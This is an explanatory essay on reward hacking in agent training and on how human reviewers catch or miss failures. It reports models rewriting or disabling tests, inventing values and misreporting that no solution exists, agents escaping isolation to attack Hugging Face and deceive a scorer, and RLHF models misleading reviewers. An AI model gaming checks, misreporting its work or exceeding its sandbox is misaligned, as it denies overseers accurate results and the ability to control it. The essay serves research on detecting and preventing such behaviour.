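Suppose a test program gives the expense agent a reward of 1 when the portal shows its claim as "submitted" and 0 otherwise. Now suppose the agent can't open the hotel bill.

| What the agent does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the amount in another document and submits a correct claim for $241.58 | 1 | 1 |
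| Invents an amount of $180.00 and submits the claim | 1 | 0 |
| Tells the employee that the file is broken | 0 | 0 |

Inventing the amount is reward hacking, because it earns the proxy reward without doing the task as intended. If seven of eight attempts report the broken file and one invents an amount, GRPO strongly reinforces the invented amount and makes the seven honest reports slightly less likely. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever earned the score.

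An agent can get a high score for a wrong result without hacking the grader. It might read the bill but type $241.85 by mistake, and the status check would still accept it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls it cheating only when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. A typing mistake and an invented amount earn the same reward from the status check, but an agent can repeat the strategy of inventing an amount on every claim.

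Graders that depend on human judgement can be just as easy to satisfy without doing the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball. Reward models have similar faults. OpenAI trained one to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with it began to mention goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI then spread the habit by fine-tuning new models on those models' answers.

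### A puzzle with a test that the model can edit

To measure reward hacking, researchers need a task in which the proxy and true rewards can differ but both are easy to calculate. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an arithmetic game. The model has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing a few given numbers, using each exactly once. It receives two files and returns edited versions of both. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and `test.py` contains the function that checks the answer.

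The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned answer. The true reward is 1 only if the answer reaches the original target with the original numbers. In the main training runs, the researchers used the true reward only to count hacks. A wrong answer can pass only if the model has changed the test, the numbers or the target, so ordinary mistakes aren't counted as hacks.

One puzzle gives the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57. After several failed tries, a small Qwen model changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. A larger Qwen model rewrote the test so that it accepted anything, and left the answer empty. It claimed that an exhaustive search of simple combinations had found no solution, but the puzzle has one, 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57.

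### How cheating passed the filter

Khalifa and colleagues wanted to know whether this behaviour starts in reinforcement learning or earlier, when a model copies demonstrations. They used OpenAI's o4-mini as the teacher and had it produce about 16,000 trajectories. When it couldn't find an answer, it occasionally changed the test instead. The researchers then kept only the trajectories with a proxy reward of 1, a common way to clean a teacher's output. Of the 15,599 that remained, about 187 (1.2%) were hacks.

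The filter couldn't remove these because it relied on the same score that the cheating had inflated. It removed only failures, many of them presumably honest, so it slightly raised the share of cheating. On hard tasks this effect can be large. Suppose a teacher model works on 100 expense claims with unreadable bills. It finds the right amount elsewhere for ten of them, invents an amount for another ten and reports the problem for the other 80. A filter that checks whether the claim was submitted keeps 20 trajectories, half of them with invented amounts, and leaves the student no examples of reporting the problem.

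The researchers tested eight Llama and Qwen models with about 3 to 8 billion weights. When trained with reinforcement learning alone on 4,000 new puzzles, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have edited the files just as easily.

This changed when the models first copied the filtered trajectories. They still hardly ever cheated right after copying, but several started to within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most probable next token, and on 85.0% when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B, which had copied the same data, stayed near zero. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training explains such differences,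 but they didn't test this.

Such a small number of examples can matter because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that occurs during training. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one that cheats. With one group for each of 4,000 puzzles, training can reinforce cheating in about 310 groups. The effect is strongest in groups where every honest attempt fails.

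The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by disabling the test, as its teacher had. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without demonstrations, always cheated by changing the target. Cheating also replaced honest work in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which solved fewer puzzles correctly as they learned to cheat.

### Does more cheating in the data do more harm?

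Khalifa and colleagues next built sets of 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They trained three small models to imitate these demonstrations, then trained them further with rewards. The table shows roughly how often the models cheated by the end of training.

| Model | 5% hacks in the data | 10% or 20% hacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
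| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

All three models started cheating later with the 5% set than with the others. Llama-3.2-3B rarely cheated when 1.2% of its demonstrations were hacks, but it cheated as much at 5% as at 20%.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks causes the difference. But every set was the same size, so the number of hacks rose with the proportion, from 100 to 400, and the test can't separate their effects. It doesn't show whether 100 hacks would do less harm among 20,000 demonstrations than among 2,000. The paper also doesn't explain how one set came to have 400 hacks when the original collection contained only about 187.

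### How far the cheating spreads

An agent that has learned to cheat on one task may cheat on others. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of their trained models HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. They used another model to look for hacks among the solutions that passed these tests. The share of hacks rose from 4% before training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after copying and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, the share was between 10% and 14% for all three models.

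The models cheated differently on these problems. One model, asked to write a function that works for any list of numbers, wrote one that returned 6 for the first list in the tests, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else. The models had therefore learned something more general than how to disable one test. But these were still programming problems, and the instructions again said that only passing the test counted. The percentages are approximate because the model used to detect hacks sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.

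In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested whether cheating spreads more widely. They fine-tuned models on simple conversations in which an assistant games the way its answers are scored, often on tasks unrelated to computers. The models then cheated on unfamiliar tasks too, and some became misaligned in unrelated ways. As Khalifa and colleagues point out, most of the demonstrations were deliberate examples of cheating. The experiment shows what can happen when a model learns mainly from cheating, which is very different from training on a collection in which 1% of the demonstrations are unnoticed hacks.

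In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied cheating that models learn through rewards. They taught Anthropic's models about particular hacks, using prompts or extra training documents, and then trained them on exploitable programming tasks from the company's real training. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A firm could therefore find such an agent pleasant and honest in conversation and still be wrong about how it handles expense claims.

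The models had information about the hacks in advance, so the experiment is better evidence of what can happen once a model cheats than of how often models start cheating on their own. Anthropic's training tasks and models are also private, so other researchers have to reconstruct the experiment.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained an open Llama model with 70 billion weights on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made wrong, so that a correct solution would fail. The prompt hinted at shortcuts, such as ending the program before any test runs. In the runs where the model learned to hack the tests, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

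The researchers then measured misalignment in ten ways. In one scenario, a company plans to install a system that detects misaligned AI models, and the model could use blackmail to stop it. In another, the model assists a trading firm that will expand its AI programme if one more human manager breaks the rules, so the model could gain by framing a colleague. The other eight measures came from conversations with an automated auditor. The five runs that learned to hack had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Misalignment rose as the hacking started, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise.

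Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour. Two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, learned to cheat on many kinds of programming tasks without becoming noticeably more deceptive or hostile elsewhere. Nobody had described the hacks to them beforehand. They may have learned a set of tricks without associating them with bad behaviour in general, but differences in the models or the training tasks could also explain the result.

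A model can also learn to favour what the grader rewards over its instructions without becoming malicious. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI, on what OpenAI's o3 does when the two conflict. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader. An expense agent with this tendency would cause trouble whenever the firm's rules conflict with the portal's checks.

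### Better graders and cleaner demonstrations

The most direct remedy is to make the hack fail. The expense grader can check the whole claim instead of only its status. It can also reward the agent for reporting a bill that really is unreadable, so that an honest report doesn't always score worse than the hack. In Countdown-Code, a grader with its own copy of the puzzle and the test would have made the models' edits useless. Khalifa and colleagues recommend making the test read-only and keeping it separate from the files an agent may edit.

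Jose and Stastny's results support this approach. When they fixed the loopholes in their programming tasks, the model couldn't learn to hack and didn't become more misaligned.

Finding every loophole is hard, however. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking an environment for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". An agent asked to fix a bug might search for the solution online or read a later version of the code that already contains the fix. According to Rogero, when the Qwen team blocked some of the commands that agents used to reach GitHub, a code-sharing website, the agents tried other commands.

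Developers should also make sure the task is possible. If it isn't, every honest attempt fails, and cheating is the only behaviour that training can reinforce. Having a second trainer solve the task without seeing the solution therefore helps prevent reward hacking as well as wasted computing.

When agents start with demonstrations, developers can remove hacks from those demonstrations before training. Khalifa and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B and kept the reinforcement learning the same, including the editable test. The model then almost never cheated, and its average true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. Somebody has to check the real result of every demonstration, but only once. For the expense agent, a program could compare each recorded claim with the right amount. Removing hacks from demonstrations can't protect a model like Qwen2.5-3B, which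 discovered its hack without any demonstrations.

### Penalties and prohibitions

A developer who can detect a hack during training can reduce its reward. Khalifa and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct solution, 0 for a failure and 1 − p for a hack, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better, while the model kept improving at the real task. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on other problems, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

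But even the largest of these penalties leaves a hack with a reward of 0.25, more than an honest failure gets. With GRPO, this matters a lot on hard tasks. The table shows the advantages for two groups of eight attempts, excluding the researchers' small bonus for correct formatting.

| Attempts in the group | Correct | Hack | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hack, 7 failures | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
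| 4 correct, 1 hack, 3 failures | +0.99 | −0.59 | −1.12 |

When no attempt in a group solves the task, penalising the hack with a smaller reward doesn't change its advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the reduction. The penalty discourages hacking only in groups with enough correct solutions. Arithmetic puzzles probably often produced such groups, but difficult expense claims may not. A firm that can recognise an invented amount should score it no higher than an honest report of the problem, and preferably lower.

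Penalizing cheating also requires a reliable way to detect it. In Countdown-Code, a program can do this just by comparing the returned files with the originals. A grader can't check an expense claim this way without the correct amount to compare it with.

Forbidding cheating in the prompt worked badly. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence that told Qwen2.5-7B not to modify the test, and in another run they added a sterner warning against any kind of trick. Cheating fell quickly in both runs, but the share of puzzles the model really solved settled at about 40% with the milder sentence and fell to zero with the sterner one.

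Prohibitions don't reliably stop a model that has already learned to cheat, either. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test in which METR varied the instructions for a task that a model hacked 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and the rate was 95% when the instructions asked the model to use only methods the designer probably intended. The lowest rate, with "Please do not reward hack", was still 70%.

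### Permission to cheat

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, does the opposite. The developer states in the training prompt that the hack is allowed, then removes this permission before putting the model to work. The expense agent's training prompt might read: "This portal is a test copy. Get the claim to 'submitted' in any way you can." If the agent then invents an amount, it is following its instructions. The developer hopes it learns to exploit graders when it has permission, without becoming more dishonest in general.

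In Countdown-Code, models trained with such a prompt cheated nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the prompt. But Qwen2.5-7B solved few puzzles honestly early in training and only partly recovered, so penalties and clean demonstrations worked better. An expense agent that invents amounts during training gets little practice reading bills.

Inoculation did more to stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour. In one version, Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour here. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that hadn't learned to. Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompting was also the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

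The evidence for inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind triggers in the context. An expense agent might behave well in ordinary tests but start inventing amounts again if the firm's prompt calls the portal a test copy. Rogero adds that nobody understands well why inoculation works, and that its developers recommend it only as one of several defences.

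### Why documents didn't do the same job

Inoculation prompting also requires control over the prompts in all later training, which a developer doesn't have if customers will train the model further. Jose and Stastny asked whether the model could learn the same idea in advance. They had Claude models generate roughly 56,000 articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. They then trained the Llama model on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, before the reinforcement learning.

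The model appeared to accept the idea. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and judged its own hacks more favourably than before. But after reward training taught it to hack, it became more misaligned than the model that had never trained on the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model, and its average was higher on all ten measures. It also started hacking sooner.

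Training on the documents had already raised misalignment in the scenario about the monitoring system, before any hacking. That doesn't explain the whole result, because the difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link that already existed in the model between reward hacking and bad behaviour. To find out whether documents can influence later training at all, they wrote about 19,000 others with a new claim, that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. This time, the model trained on the documents gave more answers based on consequences after learning to hack, as intended, while a model that hadn't trained on them didn't. Documents may therefore be better at creating a new association than at overriding an old one.

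The experiment used only one base model and one set of programming tasks, and the documents were few compared with a language model's original training text. More documents, or documents about the specific hacks, might work better. Still, the result is a warning for developers who rely on asking a model what it believes, because this model gave the desired answers and then developed in the opposite direction.

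### How common cheating is now

By early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. But in June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

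This made it hard to determine what the model could do. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
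| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate could differ with other wording.

Other models cheat too. Rogero reports that Cursor, a programming software company, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article from Secure AI Now, reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. These percentages can't be compared directly because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

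It is also unclear whether better models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, found the same, except among Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, found that better models cheat less. Rogero sees a clearer trend in the methods of cheating, which have become more elaborate. The interviewees may therefore have been right about the simple hacks they knew, while newer models found others.

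In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went far beyond their test environment while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software. Faults in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive the scorer.

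The incident happened during an evaluation, not a training run, as OpenAI (2026) stated at the time, so it can't show by itself how the agents learned to act this way. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate earlier incidents in training. But OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 calls reward hacking common in both training and evaluations, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company found signs that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their environment when their normal tools were missing or broken. One agent that had to recreate a program used a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward for completing the task.

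## Which failures do trainers catch, and which do they miss?

Some of the expense agent's failures are visible in the finished claim. A reviewer who checks only the claim will miss others, which are visible only in the agent's actions, in the original documents or in a comparison of many claims.

| Failure | Expense case | What the reviewer has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | The agent claims $286.40 for the hotel instead of $241.58 | The claim and the correct amount |
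| Harmful or unauthorised step before a correct result | The agent claims $241.58 but opens a colleague's pay slip on the way | The agent's actions |
| Result that only looks right | The agent can't open the bill, invents $180.00 and adds a tidy note about the trip | The bill itself |
| Tendency across many runs | When a charge could be private or business, the agent usually picks business | Many claims side by side |

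### Wrong results

People usually agree on whether an agent has done its task. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged 931 runs by phone agents, and pairs who judged the same run agreed 88.4% of the time on average. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests how well computer-use agents recover from errors, two annotators agreed on 89.2% to 98.6% of runs, depending on the agent.

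Percentages like these can mislead when most runs have the same outcome, as with the judge that accepted every expense claim. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 98.6% agreement was for runs by OpenCUA-72B, where κ was 0.86, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. For the agent with 89.2% agreement, κ was 0.77, which implies chance agreement of about 53%. After correcting for chance, the reviewers did almost as well on the second agent as on the first.

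Two reviewers can also agree because they overlooked the same detail. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had labelled successful and found that eight had failed. One task asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had chosen one with a picture of a phone screen. If a developer used such labels to select demonstrations, more than a quarter of them would be examples of failure.

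### Harmful steps before a correct result

If the expense agent opens a colleague's pay slip and then files a correct claim, the claim contains no trace of it, so the reviewer has to read the trajectory to catch it. This took 8 to 12 minutes per run in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents at work and mostly reviewed the finished output. The researchers suspect that the developers had little reason to watch because the tasks were small and simple.

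People who watch an agent work can still miss some of its actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on manipulative websites, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight of them said they switched back and forth and often missed actions as a result. Supervision still helped, mainly because participants often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected.

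Reviewers also find it harder to describe how a run went wrong than what harm it did. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with a background in agent safety classified 50 unsafe runs. Their answers matched the benchmark's final labels in 80% to 88% of cases for the type of harm, but in only 60% to 72% for the way the agent failed. Every run was unsafe, so these figures don't measure how often the students would have noticed the harm in ordinary work.

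A trainer who corrects agents has to find the step where the agent first went wrong. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) gives its reviewers a useful rule for this, which is to ignore harmless exploration and mark the first point where the agent did, left out or wrongly assumed something that made success clearly less likely.

Even with a definition, people tend to mark the mistake too late. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), one person with a software background marked the mistakes in 40 runs, 30 of which were failures. The researchers compared the marks with estimates of the agent's chance of success at each step. The reader rarely flagged a successful run, but put most marks where the chance of success had already fallen or wasn't changing. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same runs and found no mistake in 11 of the 30 failures. One reader is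 a very small sample, but the result suggests why a human takeover, which can supply good training data, may start too late to teach the agent how to avoid the error.

### Results that only look right

In the classic example of a failure that trainers miss, a simulated robot hand fooled its observer by hovering in front of a ball. The example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early project that trained agents with a reward model based on people's choices between two short clips. About 900 choices, less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

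The person who judged the robot hand saw the scene from only one angle, so they couldn't tell how far away things were. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see. Asking the person to look harder probably wouldn't have helped, because the picture didn't contain enough information about depth.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on rewards that come from people's judgements. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and another wrote programs. People judged each model's work from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

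| Task and source of the reward | Reviewers' errors | Wrong answers that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the training, reviewers approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though it was hardly more correct. Each reading question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since the programming reviewers spent slightly longer on each program after the training and wrote slightly more tests.

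The programming model had learned to pass the kind of tests people write. Reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, it produced wrong programs that passed all of a reviewer's own tests, and its code was harder to read. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from a reward that missed the same errors the reviewers missed. The models were small and the time limits short, so the exact rates may not apply to experts who have an hour to review a program.

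In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified the defect when a check failed visibly. When the code passed the checks despite the defect, they often missed it but were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

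*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who check an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. When it couldn't find the youth price, it usually estimated one. This happened in six runs, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether finished answers were right. They correctly judged 83% to 100% of the right answers but far fewer of the wrong ones:

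| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% |
| List of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This could be why the flowchart, which shows the process best, did worst. But each summary was used with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers then developed the list further and tested it on 12 people, who found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. People who missed an error were also more confident than before.

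The safest habit for the expense reviewer is to open the hotel bill and work out the amount before she reads the agent's note. If she reads a plausible explanation for the $180.00 first, she may only check whether it makes sense.

### Tendencies across many runs

Suppose hotel bills often include a charge that could be private or business, such as late check-out, and the firm's trainers count it as business half the time. The agent counts it as business in seven of ten claims. An impartial agent, which would match the trainers' rate on average, has a 17% chance of doing so in seven or more, so a reviewer who reads those ten claims has little reason to suspect bias. Its chance of doing so in 70 or more of 100 claims is about 1 in 25,000. But if ten reviewers read ten claims each, perhaps none of them will notice the bias.

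Someone has to decide beforehand to count these cases, and also to count the habits that a student model can pick up from its teacher. Filters that check one trajectory at a time miss those habits.

Signs of cheating can also be spread over one long run. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had two models judge whether agents had cheated. In a task with no signal to find, the judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking. In all of them, the evidence lay in the course of the run rather than directly in the code. Cheating was also associated with repeatedly keeping the version with the best visible score. Each of those decisions would look normal to a reviewer on its own. Because the judges were models, the study didn't measure how often a person would have seen the pattern.

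### How many spot checks are enough

No firm can have people read every demonstration, so reviewers check a random sample. If a fraction f of the demonstrations cheat and a reviewer checks n of them, the probability that her sample contains no cheating is

(1 − f)ⁿ

In the Countdown-Code experiment, 1.2% of the examples were cheats. A sample of 100 examples would contain no cheats about 30% of the time, and a sample of 250 about 5% of the time.

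This assumes the reviewer recognises every cheat she reads. If she recognises each with probability q, the formula becomes (1 − qf)ⁿ. The studies of people judging convincing wrong answers suggest that q can be near a half.

| Demonstrations checked | Misses all cheats, if she recognises every one | Misses all cheats, if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 55% |
| 250 | 5% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 5% |

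Finding no cheating in a sample of demonstrations doesn't prove that there is none in the whole collection. If a reviewer who never misses cheating finds none in 250 demonstrations, that is reasonable evidence that less than about 1.2% of the collection contains it. Even a rate below that limit could be too high, since Khalifa and colleagues conclude that about 1% is enough for a model to learn the behaviour. Similar evidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks. At 8 to 12 minutes each, these would take 400 to 600 hours and cost $20,000 to $30,000 at $50 an hour.

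Checking a sample also leaves most of the cheats in place. In that experiment, a reviewer who checked 250 of the 15,599 demonstrations would find about three of the 187 cheats on average. Those few are still useful as a warning, because once the reviewer knows what the cheat looks like, a program can search the whole collection for it.

She can also choose a better sample. Cheating is most likely where honest work fails, so she should look first at claims with unreadable bills. If half of those claims contain invented amounts, checking ten will almost certainly turn up at least one. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, combines the two approaches. Automatic tests and model judges flag suspicious solutions, a person makes the final decision on these, and the researchers also spot-check unflagged solutions.

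### Stopping an agent before it acts

A trainer who reads a trajectory afterwards can't undo a payment the agent has made. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether a person could prevent every serious mistake while an agent was learning. The agents played Atari games, and for the first 4.5 hours one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent was about to do something forbidden, the researcher replaced the action with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on the researcher's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

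| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | Never happened |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defences | Never happened |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents reached the forbidden outcome more than 10,000 times in each game. Penalties alone reduced this number but never stopped the mistakes. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad the outcome was and had to reach it again to relearn this.

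Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where points were easier to get. An early Blocker prevented this until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, which presumably looked too different from the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, after which deaths fell to a twentieth of their previous rate.

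The human labour needed for such a Blocker is roughly

time per observation × observations per forbidden action × number of examples needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of forbidden actions took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). But a better agent makes fewer mistakes to learn from. If it attempted a forbidden action only once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. For an expense agent that makes one forbidden click in 1,000, a trainer who needs three seconds per action would have to watch for 100 hours to collect the same number.

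The games were also unusually favourable because the researchers chose mistakes that a person could prevent at the last moment. An overseer can stop the expense agent from clicking "Submit", but she may not know that it copied the wrong amount 12 steps earlier.

Later systems reduce how much a person has to watch. Magentic-UI, the tool in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, asks the user to approve actions that can't be reversed. That would catch an agent submitting a claim, but probably not one looking at a pay slip. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for robots, trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person can still take over in an emergency. How people supervise agents may matter more for preventing problems than for correcting them. In a comparison for computer-use agents cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports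 They Author* (2026), the way people supervised affected how many problematic actions they encountered more than how well they corrected them.

### The trainers' own errors

The researchers themselves mislabelled the Road Runner frames, so mistakes aren't limited to hurried contractors. But haste probably makes mistakes more common. Trainers often work under tight time limits, and a reviewer who has seven minutes for a run that takes ten to read has to skip part of it.

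More time doesn't ensure that trainers catch failures. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested contractors whom OpenAI also used to train ChatGPT. Half had at least five years' experience programming in Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing one piece of code, but missed many deliberately inserted bugs. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors writing short reviews with few comments. Some contractors also lacked knowledge of the particular software, and some bugs were hard to find.

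Clear criteria help reviewers agree. When McAleese and colleagues had contractors compare several reviews of the same code, the contractors agreed more often if they had a description of a known bug. For expense claims, this means giving reviewers the correct amount and the relevant rule instead of asking which of two claims is better. Some failures will remain hard to judge. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the agent's report, were easier to judge than failures in the agent's assessment of its own work.

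Trainers also shouldn't grade themselves. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated their own reviews higher than independent raters did.

A contractor may also let a model do the review, and Barber and Denain's researcher complained that this is hard to detect. It makes agreement between reviewers misleading. If two contractors paste the same expense claim into the same chatbot, they may both approve an invented amount, and the firm will record that they agreed. Asking each reviewer to mark the line on the bill that supports her verdict would make it a little harder to rely on a chatbot, though a chatbot can pick out a line too.

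A firm can measure how much its reviewers miss by planting faulty claims among the real ones. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted faults, her q in the spot-check formula is about 0.6. But the planted faults have to resemble real ones. In the OpenAI study, contractors inserted bugs that were more severe and harder to find than the mistakes people had already caught in ChatGPT's code.

### Model critics

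McAleese and colleagues used those inserted bugs to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's faults. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also flagged trivial issues and nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones made fewer false claims than the model alone and caught a similar number of bugs. The code samples were short, so the study provides little evidence about agents that change many files over hundreds of steps.

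The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it found a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor lowered the rating substantially. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The difference overstates the critic's help because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged. A reviewer may also accept a false criticism because it sounds convincing.

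Among the methods for improving reviews, these have measured results:

| Quality control | Measured result | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the labels and retraining | Deaths fell to a twentieth in Road Runner | One game, one set of labels |
| Having an expert re-check successes | 8 of 30 were wrong | Small sample |
| Having a second person rate "flawless" answers | 6% received a poor rating | The second person may be wrong |
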